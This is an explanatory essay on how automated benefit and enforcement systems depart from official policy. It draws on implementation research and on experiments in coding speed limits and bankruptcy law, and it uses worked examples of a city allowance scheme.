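# When Automated Decision Systems Depart from Official Policy

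## What counts as a departure from official policy?

An automated decision system departs from official policy when it decides a case in a way the organisation's rules do not allow, or skips a step they require. Suppose a city pays an allowance to residents who earn up to 1,500 a month. An officer may waive the limit where a refusal would cause hardship, and must consider a waiver whenever a claimant reports hardship. The city then installs software that compares each income with the limit and sends out decision letters. A woman who earns 1,700 and faces eviction reports hardship, and the software refuses her. An officer could lawfully have refused her too, but the system departed from policy because the rules required an officer to consider a waiver and none did.

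An Australian advisory council published principles for software of this kind in 2004. The guide that grew out of them, now the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automated Decision-making* (2025), covers programs that make decisions, recommend them, or only gather or match the facts. "Decision system" here means the software together with the procedure around it. The procedure matters because the same program can be harmless under one procedure and unlawful under another. If the city's software had only recommended refusals, and an officer had read each hardship claim and been free to decide differently, the woman facing eviction would have had the judgement she was entitled to under the rules.

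### The layers of official policy

Official policy means the rules that bind an organisation or that it has publicly adopted. Leaving constitutions aside, statutes, the acts a legislature passes, rank highest. Regulations come next. The New Zealand Cabinet Office's *Authority to make secondary legislation* defines such rules as law that someone other than Parliament makes under a power delegated in an Act. Published guidance ranks below regulations and explains how an organisation will apply the law. The internal manual that staff work from ranks below published guidance.

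When two layers conflict, the higher one prevails. The Washington State Department of Enterprise Services' *Hierarchy of Legal/Regulatory and Policy Authority* (2022) ranks that state's layers, from the US Constitution down through state statutes and the administrative code to the forms of individual programmes. A regulation that goes beyond the Act it was made under is ultra vires (beyond the power of the body that made it), but only a court can strike it down, according to *General Objects and Intentions of the Act*, a New Zealand text on parliamentary review of regulations.

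The distinction between regulation and guidance causes the most difficulty. In the United States, legislative rules have the force of law, while general statements of policy only advise the public and are not binding (Congressional Research Service, 2016). Guidance is easier to write and change, since officials can usually produce it without consulting outsiders or putting it before a legislature. *Judicial Review and Guidance* records a long-standing worry that governments use this freedom to get round the statute.

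Yet guidance without the force of law can still bind the officials who apply it, even if the same guidance does not bind a judge on appeal. Benefit officers at the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) must follow approved guidance when they apply the law to a claim. In American Medicare appeals, under the rules that FindLaw reproduces, manual instructions do not bind judges, but judges owe them "substantial deference" and must explain any refusal to follow them.

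According to *Q4*, advice from Crown Law, the New Zealand government's legal office, a decision-maker may lawfully follow a policy but must consider the merits of each case and remain open to persuasion that an exception is due. An officer who makes a justified exception and records the reasons has therefore not departed from official policy. But software that applies the same guidance identically to everyone may well have departed from it, because claimants have no way to argue for an exception.

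An unpublished manual ranks lowest. In *Lumba*, which the UK Supreme Court decided in 2011, the Home Secretary had used an unpublished policy that contradicted the published one to detain foreign nationals after their prison sentences. According to the case report in the Law Gazette's *Damages*, a decision-maker had to follow published policy unless there were good reasons not to, and could not rely on an unpublished policy to make lawful an action inconsistent with the published one. So comparing a decision system with the staff manual alone cannot show that the system follows official policy. If the manual misstates the statute, software that matches the manual exactly departs from official policy in every case the misstatement affects.

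### Forbidden results and missing judgements

Let x be the facts about a case that the organisation holds or that policy requires it to find out. Let P(x) be the set of decisions that official policy allows for x, and let S(x) be the decision that the system returns. An outcome departure occurs when S(x) is not in P(x).

Suppose the city's software also has a fault that makes it count a rent rebate as income, although the regulations tell officers to ignore rebates. Here is what would happen to four claimants.

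| Claimant | P(x) | S(x) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earns 1,400 | {grant} | grant | No departure |
| Earns 1,400 and has a rebate of 200 | {grant} | refuse | Outcome departure |
| Earns 1,700, reports no hardship | {refuse} | refuse | No departure |
| Earns 1,700, faces eviction and reports hardship | {grant, refuse} | refuse | Procedural departure |

Policy gives an officer discretion, the power to choose among permitted results, when P(x) has more than one member, but not when it has only one. The Commonwealth Ombudsman lists the usual signs of discretion in a statute: the word "may", a range of options, or a broad standard such as a "fit and proper person". Lawyers can disagree about what belongs in P(x) under a broad standard, and in those cases the notation is no more precise than the policy.

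The claimant in the bottom row suffered a procedural departure, because policy required a step, weighing hardship, that nobody took. The refusal itself is in P(x), so comparing S(x) with P(x) will never reveal the problem. An examiner needs the record of how the decision was made. In 2004 the Australian council saw this danger and thought that systems that make decisions by themselves generally suit only the non-discretionary parts of a decision. The Commonwealth Ombudsman notes that the courts have not settled whether a person must exercise every discretion, and tells agencies to avoid automating discretions until they have taken outside legal advice.

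The objection that a permitted result harms no one, however the system reached it, has some force where everyone knows that the proper procedure would have led to the same result. It has much less in the city's case, because nobody knows what an officer would have decided about the eviction. A similar objection arose in *Lumba*, where the Home Secretary could lawfully have detained the same men for the same period under the published policy. The majority still held the detention unlawful. The UK Constitutional Law Association's *Lumba v. Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2011) recounts that the majority awarded only nominal damages, and three of the nine judges dissented.

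### Why the two rates need separate reporting

Suppose the city decides 10,000 cases in a year. In 300 of them, the software returns a result that the policy forbids, so the outcome departure rate is 3 per cent. In another 500, the result is permissible but the case needed a judgement that nobody made, so the procedural departure rate is 5 per cent.

A combined figure of 8 per cent defective decisions would be correct, because the two groups do not overlap, but it would be of little use because they need different remedies. The 300 need a corrected decision, and a programmer can prevent more such errors by fixing the rebate fault. The 500 need an officer to consider their hardship claims for the first time, and testing the code cannot show how many of them, if any, would have the limit waived. If the city fixed only the rebate fault, the combined rate would fall from 8 to 5 per cent, which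 would look like general progress even though the hardship claims were still going unread.

The choice of denominator also matters. If only 800 of the 10,000 cases called for a hardship judgement, the 5 per cent of all cases becomes 62.5 per cent of the claimants the waiver exists to protect.

American payment statistics draw a similar line. OMB (2021), the White House budget office, tells federal agencies to class a payment as "technically improper" if the right person received the right amount but the agency failed to follow a statute or regulation on the way, for instance by paying before it had obtained evidence that a regulation requires. Breaches of merely internal requirements do not count. For fiscal year 2025, according to GAO's *Improper Payments*, a report by the audit office of the US Congress, agencies estimated about $186 billion in improper payments:

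- $153.1 billion in overpayments
- $10.0 billion in underpayments
- $8.4 billion in technically improper payments
- $14.3 billion in payments that the agencies could not classify

These figures cover mistakes by staff and claimants as well as by software. They also provide little information about discretion. OMB asks agencies to review whether the requirement they skipped was necessary to pay the right amount to the right person. That question is reasonable for a missing signature but makes less sense for a hardship waiver, where there is no right amount until somebody has decided on the waiver.

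The "case and procedural error rate" for SNAP, the American food aid programme, mixes the two kinds. It covers households that a state turned down, cut off or suspended, and it counts both inaccurate decisions and procedural failures, such as an unclear notice. *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2025), from the agriculture department (USDA), gives a national rate of 43.81 per cent for fiscal year 2024, with South Dakota at 7.07 and Georgia at 82.30. The Georgia figure does not show how many families wrongly lost food aid and how many received a defective letter about a correct decision. SNAP's payment error rate, which USDA (2025) put at 10.93 per cent for the same year, covers households that received benefits. It does not measure refused applications or faulty notices, as *What to Know About the SNAP PER*, a briefing from the association of state welfare agencies (APHSA), explains.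 The two rates cannot be added together because they describe different households.

### Launch faults, drift and their lookalikes

Some departures exist from the day a system launches, such as the city's rebate fault, which a test against the regulations before launch could have caught. Drift is a departure that appears or grows later. It can happen when P(x) changes but the software doesn't. In Australia, an amendment changed "must" to "may", but welfare payments were still cancelled automatically "without consideration of the job seeker's circumstances", according to the International Ombudsman Institute's *Automation*. S(x) can also change under the same policy, because a programmer patches the code or a data supplier starts to send gross income in a field that used to hold net income. A procedural departure can grow with no change to the rules or the code, for example if officers who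 once read every recommendation begin to approve them in batches.

Applying a bad policy faithfully is not a departure. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz et al., 2026) describes a hypothetical rule that denies benefits to anyone with more than six months of continuous unemployment, and notes that it may discriminate against women on maternity leave. If the statute contains that rule, software that enforces it returns what the statute allows, and it is up to the legislature to fix the rule. But if the rule comes only from a manual and a statute forbids the discrimination, the statute prevails as the higher layer, P(x) excludes the refusal, and the same code produces an outcome departure.

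A decision can be wrong and still follow policy. OMB gives the example of an agency that has no access to a recipient's latest income, runs every check it can, finds the application in order and pays too much. The payment was wrong, but policy allowed it on the facts that the agency held or had a duty to find out. If the agency had skipped an income check that a regulation required, it would have departed from policy. The same applies to predictions. If policy authorises a jobcentre to offer training to people whom a model rates as likely to stay unemployed, and one of them finds work the next week, the model's prediction was wrong but the jobcentre followed its policy.

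Machine-learning researchers use the term "concept drift" for a change in the relationship between a model's inputs and what it predicts. For example, after a factory closes, workers who would once have found jobs within weeks may take a year. The model becomes less accurate although the policy has not changed, and this is a departure only if the policy sets an accuracy standard that the model no longer meets. Conversely, a legislature may change who qualifies for training while the model still predicts long unemployment as accurately as before, and a monitor that tracks only accuracy would not detect the problem.

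### Kinds of decision system

How a departure arises, and how easy it is to see, depends on how the system represents its rules. In a hand-coded system, programmers write each business rule, an instruction meant to carry out a piece of policy, and a reader can in principle compare it with the policy sentence it came from. Rystrøm and colleagues classify Florida's, Texas's and California's benefit platforms as hand-coded, and attribute their failures mostly to wrongly coded rules or distortions of policy inside the software. They also warn that thousands of intersecting rules can be too many for a person to follow, even when each one is readable.

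A scoring formula adds up weighted facts about a person to produce a number. Officials may choose the weights, or a statistical method may derive them from past cases. The Allegheny Family Screening Tool in Pennsylvania, for example, scores a family's risk of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20 with a formula fitted to old child welfare records. Auditors can read the weights in such a formula, and they often find a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing the policy names. The city might, for instance, use the number of missed rent payments as its measure of hardship.

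Larger trained models also learn from past cases, but in a form that even experts cannot usefully read. Amazon trained one on ten years of CVs to screen job applicants, and later scrapped it because it marked down applications that mentioned women's colleges or women's sports. Nobody had written that rule, so reading the code would not have revealed it. An examiner has to test such models from the outside, by feeding in cases and comparing S(x) with P(x).

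A language model is first trained on general text, usually by an outside company, and an organisation then gives it instructions in ordinary language. Those instructions can include the written policy, but the model may not follow it. New York City's MyCity chatbot, launched to help business owners with local regulations, wrongly told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. A model's explanation of its answer is no substitute for a business rule either, since Rystrøm and colleagues caution that the explanation need not match what produced the answer. Some organisations now connect language models to databases and other software so that they can act over many steps. For such an agent, S(x) is a sequence of actions, and policy may forbid an intermediate action even where it allows the final one.

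## Why does policy change on its way to the front line?

Organisations departed from their own policies long before they automated decisions. In the 1970s political scientists began to ask why public programmes so often turned out differently from the laws behind them, in work that became known as implementation research. Its explanations concern legislators, managers and the staff who deal with the public. Automated decision systems replace some of these people and give new power to others, so each explanation implies something different about where departures will occur after automation.

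### Seventy clearances in Oakland

The field's most famous book, Pressman and Wildavsky's *Implementation* (1973; third edition 1984), is about a federal jobs project in Oakland, California. The US Economic Development Administration was to pay for a hangar and a terminal, and a company would lease the terminal, expand and hire minority workers. According to O'Toole's *The EDA in Oakland* (2011), the money was available, local leaders seemed to be in favour and there was little conflict, but several years later almost nothing had happened.

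Pressman and Wildavsky blamed everyday causes. Many separate bodies had to approve the project, and agreements could break down later. They counted 70 clearances. If each has a probability p of going through, independent of the others, the probability that all 70 go through is p^70. When p is 0.99, that is about 0.49, so even a project that nobody seriously opposes has about an even chance of getting every clearance.

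Bowen replied in 1982 that real officials try again after a refusal, bundle several clearances into one deal, and win over an influential agency first so that others follow. The table shows how much difference a second attempt would make if it had the same chance of success as the first.

| Chance of each clearance | All 70 at the first attempt | All 70 with one second attempt allowed |
|---|---|---|
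| 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.99 |
| 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.84 |
| 0.90 | 0.0006 | 0.49 |

Another of Bowen's tactics was to cut the policy down so that it needs fewer approvals. This makes it more likely that something gets built, but the result is no longer quite what the legislature funded. Alexander (1989), in *Improbable Implementation*, went further and found no empirical basis for the probabilities used in the Oakland calculation. The calculation therefore shows that small risks compound, but not how often programmes fail.

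Several people also handle a rule before it becomes working software. Suppose five people in turn interpret, specify, code, test and install each business rule, and each preserves its meaning 98 times in 100. About 90 per cent of the rules would keep their meaning, so a system with 200 rules would start with about 19 wrong ones. These figures are hypothetical, like Oakland's, and a good tester, like Bowen's second attempt, gives a failed step another chance to succeed. But a failure in software is harder to notice. When a missing clearance held up the Oakland project, anyone could see that there was no terminal, whereas software with a misread rule still runs and sends out letters.

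### Policy made at the counter

*The Policy Implementation Process* (1975), by Donald Van Meter and Carl Van Horn, is an early statement of the top-down view. In this view, implementation starts only after a legislature has set goals and committed money, or a court has ruled, and researchers study whether the organisation carries out those goals. If policy changes on the way down, it is because of a fault in the process, such as unclear instructions, too few staff or weak supervision.

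The bottom-up view starts with front-line staff. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, Lipsky (1980) argued that teachers, police officers, welfare workers and lower-court judges in effect make policy, because they have wide discretion and too many cases to treat individually. They develop routines to handle the workload, and over thousands of encounters those routines become the policy the public receives.

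More rules do not necessarily leave staff with less discretion. Lipsky described welfare regulations as so encyclopaedic and constantly changing that nobody could expect staff to follow more than the basic ones. Some shortcuts broke an agency's rules but kept the agency running. In Boston, judges could send defendants to counselling or job training instead of prison. They referred more people than the programmes could hold, sometimes ignoring the eligibility rules, and administrators found it hard to refuse because they depended on the judges for referrals.

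Lipsky thought managers could not abolish front-line discretion, because much of the work is too complicated for a "programmed format" and because the public wants officials to respond to the person in front of them. Reformers tend to alternate between limiting discretion and restoring it. For example, schools introduced programmed learning materials to free teachers for pupils who needed more help, and critics later complained that pupils had lost their teachers' feedback. Lipsky did not believe society was ready to let machines make decisions about people. Welfare agencies have since let them make many routine decisions, but his reasons for keeping people involved still apply.

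Lipsky's *Street-Level Bureaucracy* has a gap that matters for software. *Street Level Bureaucracy and the Corrupted World of Management* objects that Lipsky pays too little attention to managers, who have considerable discretion of their own and also shape the conditions in which front-line staff use theirs. For example, a manager who sets a target of 40 cases a day limits the time staff can spend on a hardship claim, even though the rules stay the same.

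The top-down and bottom-up camps argued for years, partly because they were answering different questions. Top-down writers asked whether the legislature got what it enacted, a reasonable concern in a democracy, while bottom-up writers asked why claimants received what they did. The bottom-up side has the better case on the second question. Hupe and Hill (2016), in *And the rest is implementation*, conclude that research which treats implementation as a technical matter left over once the goals are set can only partly explain disappointing results, and that street-level research has more explanatory potential. Hupe (2014), in *What Happens on the Ground*, counts several issues from the dispute as still relatively unsolved, including how to study a policy that passes through many layers of government.

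Calling a decision a departure judges it by a top-down standard, the written rules, but the explanation need not be top-down. The woman facing eviction in the city's allowance scheme could have gone without a hardship assessment because the manual was unclear, or because the officers had stopped reading hardship claims so that they could clear a backlog.

### Vague policies and disputed ones

Matland tried to settle the dispute in *Synthesizing the Implementation Literature* (1995) by arguing that which side is right depends on how ambiguous a policy is and how much conflict surrounds it. The examples in this table are instructions the city might give about its allowance.

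| Ambiguity | Conflict | Matland's name | What mainly decides the outcome | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Administrative | Resources | "Pay by the fifth of each month" |
| Low | High | Political | Power | "Stop payment to anyone who refuses a job", where officers object |
| High | Low | Experimental | Local conditions | "Help claimants become independent" |
| High | High | Symbolic | Strength of local coalitions | "Put deserving families first" |

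The top-down account fits the first two rows best, because the instruction is clear and the central authority either has the means to enforce it or has to find them. The bottom-up account does better in the last two, where the people carrying out the policy have to work out what it means. A legislature may have left it vague on purpose. In 1955 the US Supreme Court ordered schools to desegregate "with all deliberate speed", and Southern officials used the vague phrase to delay for years.

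Software cannot leave a phrase vague in this way. To code "deserving families", a programmer or the official instructing them has to pick measurable facts, which gives the city a definition that its council never voted for. With the clear but disputed instruction, automation strengthens whoever controls the code, because officers who object to stopping payments can no longer quietly avoid doing so if the software does it. Only the policy in the first row can be put into software almost directly, and even then the city needs accurate data and people who can fix mistakes.

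### Agencies with their own preferences

Lipsky's officers depart from policy mainly because of their working conditions. Economists and political scientists who use principal-agent theory put more weight on what officials want. In this theory, a principal, such as a legislature, delegates work to an agent, such as a ministry, which knows more about the work and may prefer a different result. In *Administrative Procedures as Instruments of Political Control* (1987), Mathew McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast analysed how an agency can move policy away from the bargain its political principals struck, a problem now known as bureaucratic drift.

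The legislature can fail to reverse the agency because both chambers must agree to any change. Suppose one chamber wants the income limit for a national allowance to be 1,400, the other wants 1,600, and they compromise on 1,500. The agency prefers 1,580, so it interprets "income" generously and raises the limit to 1,580 in practice. The first chamber votes to restore 1,500, but the second blocks the bill because 1,580 is closer to what it wanted. The agency could choose any limit between 1,400 and 1,600 without being reversed, because any change would make one chamber worse off.

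McCubbins, Noll and Weingast concluded that legislatures do better to control agencies in advance, by setting procedures they must follow. If an agency must announce a change, hear from those affected and give evidence for its choice, people who stand to lose can raise the alarm before the new policy is established. Software can weaken that protection, because an agency that must consult before it rewrites a regulation may be able to change a calculation in its code without telling anyone outside, even though the effect on claimants is the same.

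Jacob Hacker's "policy drift" differs from bureaucratic drift. In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (2004), the term means that a policy's effects change because the world changes while the rules stay the same. If prices rise by half over ten years and the income limit stays at 1,500, the limit is worth only what 1,000 used to be, and the allowance no longer reaches many of the families it was meant for. Opponents of a programme can cause this just by blocking updates. Software that still enforces the limit of 1,500 follows official policy, so Hacker's drift is not a departure. Bureaucratic drift is a departure only if the agency's reading goes beyond what the statute permits, and it can exist on the day a system launches.

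### From street level to system level

Mark Bovens and Stavros Zouridis brought software into this literature with *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (2002). They studied how the Netherlands handled student grants and traffic fines, and described agencies passing through three stages. In a street-level agency, an official meets the applicant or reads the paper file and makes a judgement. In a screen-level agency, the official types facts into a computer, which guides them through the questions and works out much of the answer. In a system-level agency, the software decides routine cases by itself, and the remaining staff design the system, manage the process or answer questions from the public.

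According to Bovens and Zouridis, discretion passes from front-line officials to the people who turn the statute into software. A welfare officer who reads "household" too narrowly affects the claimants in one caseload, but a designer who does so affects every claimant. In that respect the designer is closer to a legislator than to an official, though voters and courts barely know that these designers exist.

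How far this can go depends on the kind of law. A conditional rule attaches a consequence to certain facts, such as a set fine for the owner of a car that exceeds the speed limit by 10 kilometres an hour. Goal-oriented law sets an aim and leaves the agency to choose the means, as when a statute requires a jobcentre to help people into suitable work. Conditional rules suit system-level agencies. Goal-oriented law does not specify what the programmer should write, so either officials keep the judgement or somebody first converts the aim into conditions. However, a conditional rule can require as much judgement as an aim does if it contains a word such as "reasonable" or "household".

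Zouridis and Bovens returned to the subject with Marlies van Eck in *Automated Discretion* (2020). By then agencies were also using statistical models, so the system-level staff included statisticians and data analysts as well as programmers. *Automated Discretion* called for research on how law actually becomes code, and assumed that the executive would lose decision-making power as these specialists gained it. That assumption is doubtful because in Poland's profiling of unemployed people, for instance, the labour ministry made many of the important choices itself.

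### Does automation close the gap?

Front-line discretion can survive automation. *Surveillance, Discretion and Governance in Automated Welfare* (Well, Currie and Stewart) examines ALLEGRO, the software that Germany's employment agency uses to administer its lowest tier of unemployment benefit. Parts of the process are automatic, but staff keep broad discretion. Agencies can therefore choose whether to move from street level to system level.

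Michigan made the opposite choice, according to the same article. In 2013 it launched MiDAS, a system that took over from about 400 employees who had reviewed unemployment claims. MiDAS sent people suspected of fraud a letter asking whether they had intentionally given false information, with no room for an open-ended explanation. If they did not reply adequately within ten days, the system could cut off their benefits, garnish their wages and seize their tax refunds. Well and colleagues report that 92 per cent of appeals against MiDAS succeeded in court. People with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so this is not the system's overall error rate, but the figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that removing officials brings decisions closer to the law.

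Automation can change the pattern of departures from policy without changing their average number. Each year, 300 claimants will be refused if the city wrongly counts their rent rebates as income. Before the software arrived, 20 officers shared these cases equally and 4 of them made this mistake, so they would have wrongly refused about 60 people a year. Now the city picks one of the 20 at random to explain the rule to the programmer, and the software applies that officer's version to every case. The average is still 60 wrongful refusals a year, but there is an 80 per cent chance of none and a 20 per cent chance of 300.

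Automation by itself only applies one interpretation to every claim, so whether the gap shrinks depends on how well the city chooses that interpretation. If a lawyer checks the specification and cuts the chance of a misreading to 5 per cent, the expected number of wrong decisions falls to 15. Uniformity also makes mistakes easier to fix, since one correction to the code protects every later claimant, but it makes them harder to notice. When 4 officers in 20 were wrong, two neighbours with the same income could compare letters and see that only one had been refused, whereas software with the wrong interpretation refuses both.

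This calculation covers a conditional rule with a right answer. It does not extend to discretionary decisions such as the hardship waiver.

### What to look for in the evidence

Most of these accounts could be true at once, in different parts of the same system. But they lead to different expectations about who makes the decisive choice, whether results vary between offices, and whether errors tend to favour the agency.

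| Account | Where departures should appear once software decides | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Joint action, from Pressman and Wildavsky | Where work passes between teams, with no consistent winner | Systems with many handovers are as faithful as those with few |
| Top-down, as in *The Policy Implementation Process* | Where instructions are unclear or resources short | Departures persist under clear rules and ample funding |
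| Street-level, from Lipsky | Where staff still enter facts or approve results, with differences between offices | Offices under different pressures treat similar cases alike |
| Ambiguity and conflict, from Matland | In rules that carry vague or disputed policy | Clear, undisputed rules go wrong just as often |
| Bureaucratic drift, from McCubbins, Noll and Weingast | Where agency and legislature want different things, in the direction the agency prefers | Errors run against the agency's preferences as often as with them |
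| System-level, from Bovens and Zouridis | In design choices by technical staff, identical for every similar case | Front-line staff still decide most results, or ministers make the design choices |

When most of a system's errors are too strict, the agency may have deliberately coded a rule that way to save money, or it may have made honest mistakes in both directions and caught only the generous ones because its auditors look for overpayments. Differences between offices are easier to interpret if an examiner can compare the facts in the file with what staff entered. Caseworkers who adjust the inputs until the software gives the answer they want are using a shortcut of the kind Lipsky described, which a check of the code alone would miss.

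## What goes wrong when policy is written as code?

Somebody has to turn each sentence of policy into instructions a computer can run. In 2020, Zouridis, Bovens and van Eck called for research on how this happens in practice, but there is still little of it. Researchers have run two useful experiments, one on speed limits and one on bankruptcy, in which they gave many people the same law to code and compared the results.

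### From legal text to data field

Suppose the city's regulations contain this provision: "A resident whose household income does not exceed 1,500 a month shall receive the allowance. Rent rebates are not income. An officer must consider waiving the limit where the claimant reports hardship." The table shows what happens to this provision when it is written as code.

| Step | What the city has at this point | What has gone wrong |
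|---|---|---|
| Legal text | The three sentences above | They do not define "household" |
| Interpretation | "Household" means everyone at the address | A lodger's wages now count against the claimant |
| Specification | "Refuse if income exceeds 1,500. Send hardship cases to an officer." | The rebate exclusion has disappeared |
| Business rule | If income is over 1,500, refuse and close the case. Then check for hardship. | The case closes before the hardship check |
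| Data field | One number for income and a yes/no box for hardship | The database stores an empty box as "no" |

Interpretation fills the gaps in the text, and a mistaken reading stands until a court or a senior official disagrees.

The specification, the document that tells programmers what to build, can leave out anything its author thinks too obvious to write down. In *Explainability by design*, Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025) give the example of a ban on running in a quiet area. A coder who assumes that wheelchair users do not run may leave that condition out, and the program then has no way to exclude them from the ban. Cristani and colleagues also warn that programmers working together may choose different words for the same thing. If one of the city's programmers subtracts rebates from "income" while another compares "total receipts" with the limit, the program still refuses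 people because of their rebates, even though the code contains the exclusion.

Exceptions are difficult to write as business rules because the code must specify which rule prevails. Anyone who reads that drivers may not make a U-turn at traffic lights unless a sign permits it understands that the sign overrides the ban. Cristani and colleagues use a formal logic in which the coder records which of two conflicting rules takes priority. In most ordinary code, the order of the instructions determines which rule applies, often without anyone having thought about it. The city's program contains a hardship rule, which a search of the code for "hardship" would find, but the program never reaches that rule for any claimant over the limit.

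Even a correct rule depends on its data. A program meant to send hardship cases to an officer will miss cases if the claim form has no space to report hardship, or if the database records a blank answer as "no".

Each person in this sequence usually works from the previous person's document and may never read the regulations. A tester who checks the code against the specification can therefore pass a program that refuses people because of their rebates, since the specification omits the rebate exclusion.

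### One commute, 52 programs

Programmers can code the same law very differently, even a speed limit, which looks like the easiest kind to code because the program only has to compare two numbers. In *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?* (2013), Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti recorded a car's speed over an hour-long commute and asked 52 programmers to each write, without collaborating, a program that would find violations and issue mock tickets. According to Practical Ethics' *Strict-ish liability?*, the results for that one drive ranged from no tickets to one for every sensor reading above the limit.

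Programs can differ this much even when each one correctly compares the car's speed with the limit. In a made-up example, a car records its speed once a second on a road with a limit of 50. It spends 20 seconds at 52, later 60 seconds at 54, and later still 10 seconds at 58.

| What the programmer treats as an offence | Tickets |
|---|---|
| Every reading over the limit | 90 |
| Every unbroken stretch over the limit | 3 |
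| Every stretch more than 5 over the limit | 1 |
| Every stretch more than 10 over the limit | 0 |

Legislators had little reason to choose among these rules when a police officer took one reading with a speed gun and wrote one ticket. The law leaves that choice open, but with continuous recording, the choice of rule determines whether a driver gets 90 tickets or none.

The programmers were third-year computer science students at the US military academy at West Point and had two weeks for the task, according to Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013). Shay and colleagues gave them different instructions, which affected the results. They asked one group to implement the letter of the law and another to implement its intent. They gave a third group a written specification that a computer scientist and a lawyer had checked, and explained it in person.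 Some of the students told to follow the letter of the law found that their programs issued far more tickets than a police officer would. The programs written from the specification still disagreed with one another, but by less.

Much of the variation therefore came from questions that somebody could have settled before the coding began. But a specification only makes programs agree with each other. The third group would have agreed on the wrong number if its lawyer had mistakenly treated every reading as an offence.

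It is harder to say which of the 52 programs departed from official policy. Issuing ninety tickets would be an outcome departure if the courts treat continuous speeding as one offence. Issuing no tickets might be permissible, since an officer may let a driver off for doing 52, but no legislature or police force in the example has adopted a fixed tolerance of 10 as policy. There was some reason for tolerance on this commute, because the car exceeded the speed limit on hills even with its cruise control set to the limit.

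Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) argued in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement* that laws such as speed limits were written with the unspoken assumption that enforcement would be lenient and incomplete. They therefore recommended keeping some human intervention and inefficiency in any automated system. A program that perfectly enforces the letter of a speed limit may punish far more people than the legislature expected. If the written law leaves no room for judgement, the program is still following official policy, which is a good reason to review the law before automating it.

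### Fifteen teams and a bankruptcy statute

The speed-limit experiment compared finished programs, whereas Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) observed people writing them in *Code-ifying the Law*. They asked 15 teams to each build a web tool that would question a user and predict whether an excerpt from the US Bankruptcy Code applied. They recorded the teams' screens and conversations and saved a copy of the code every 30 seconds. Nine teams consisted of one or two computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student who had professional legal experience.

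The excerpt lists debts that bankruptcy does not cancel, including debts from fraud, domestic support such as child support, and student loans unless repaying them would cause "undue hardship". Each debt has to be assessed separately, because a person who must keep paying child support may still get relief from a student loan. Courts agree on that structure. If clear, conditional rules are easy to automate, as many writers on the subject have assumed, this part should have gone well.

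Only two of the 15 tools gave correct and complete advice on all three kinds of debt. Many tools stopped asking questions too early, so a user who reported child support got no advice about student loans. Several teams of computer scientists thought that people could escape fraud debts by enrolling in school, and built this into their tools. One programmer said this did not seem right but still took it to be what the text meant. Another looked up "dependents" and stopped at a definition from tax law, although bankruptcy law defines the word differently.

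Most of the law students understood the statute, yet five of the six mixed teams also built a tool with the wrong structure. The teams lost much of the law when they turned the students' interpretation into a specification. The students found that their partners misheard spoken instructions, so they wrote outlines and flowcharts. These often failed to show where a path should end or how to handle a user with several debts, but the programmers treated the outline as final. When one law student pointed out that the tool jumped to the wrong question, the programmer answered that any problem must be in the outline, and the pair changed nothing. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing.

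The two successful teams talked more than the others about what the law meant. In one, a computer scientist found an explanation on a non-profit's website and convinced their partner to drop a misreading. In the other, the law student kept returning to the statute, asked how the code worked, and wrote the final outline as "if" and "else if" instructions.

### Why the tools were stricter than the courts

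"Undue hardship" has no agreed meaning. Most American courts apply the Brunner standard, which requires debtors to prove that they could not keep a minimal standard of living while repaying, that this will probably last, and that they have tried in good faith to repay. Other courts apply a more lenient standard, under which the judge weighs all the circumstances. Escher and colleagues found that having a lawyer on the team completely changed how the team dealt with the phrase.

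| What the tool did with "undue hardship" | Computer scientists only (9 teams) | With a law student (6 teams) |
|---|---|---|
| Left the user to interpret it | 6 | 0 |
| Borrowed a definition from disability law | 2 | 0 |
| Left out the exception, so no student loan qualified | 1 | 0 |
| Turned the courts' standards into stricter tests | 0 | 5 |
| Sent the user to a lawyer | 0 | 1 |

None of the teams of computer scientists recognised the phrase as ambiguous. Every mixed team did, but their law students believed that software needs sharp categories and looked for some. Three mixed teams used only the Brunner standard. Many of the law students replaced "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people above it. One tool asked users whether they would be unable to afford food, water or minimal basic necessities, but judges have allowed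 debtors small comforts such as a pet.

A test can be precise without being strict. For example, twice the poverty line is as easy to code as the poverty line. The law students seem to have used whatever precise threshold was available, and official thresholds often mark severe need. Their teams were stricter than the courts even though they had no budget to protect, so a government system that is too strict may be so for reasons other than money.

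The participants did not notice the errors in their tools. Escher and colleagues asked them whether court clerks without legal training could record the tool's output as the official result of a case. Of the 19 computer scientists, 15 agreed, but none of the six law students did. The law students were less cautious about using the tools for advice, and four of them would have put theirs on a public website. Two computer scientists who had discussed the law at length with their partners also refused to let the tool decide cases, and one of them was on the mixed team that got the structure right.

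The participants were students and recent graduates who worked remotely for a few hours and did not have to write formal tests or analyse requirements. Escher and colleagues think the results apply best to small non-profits and hackathons, and warn against extending them to projects with large budgets and long timelines. The failure rate, 13 teams out of 15, therefore can't be used to estimate how often government systems go wrong. The study is also too small to show whether adding a lawyer reduces structural errors, since one of the six teams with a lawyer succeeded and one of the nine without. The finding about strictness rests on one phrase in one statute, and Escher and colleagues ask for research on whether it holds elsewhere. The recordings are more persuasive about how errors arise, because they show a law student explaining the statute correctly and the finished tool getting it wrong.

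### Nine hundred wrong rules in Colorado

Professional programmers with a government contract can make the same kinds of mistake. Danielle Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) describes the Colorado Benefits Management System, which the state launched in 2004 to decide claims for food stamps, Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes) and other benefits. By Citron's count, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into the system between September 2004 and April 2007. One rule denied Medicaid to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of income and asset limits that neither federal nor state law authorised.

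The software also asked people who applied for food aid whether they were "beggars". Escher and colleagues note that the word appeared in no statute and in none of the state's supplementary administrative material, so the coding had added something to the policy. Additions are harder to find than omissions for an examiner who starts from the law, because checking that each line of the statute has a matching rule will not uncover a rule that matches no line. The examiner also has to go through the code and check where each rule came from.

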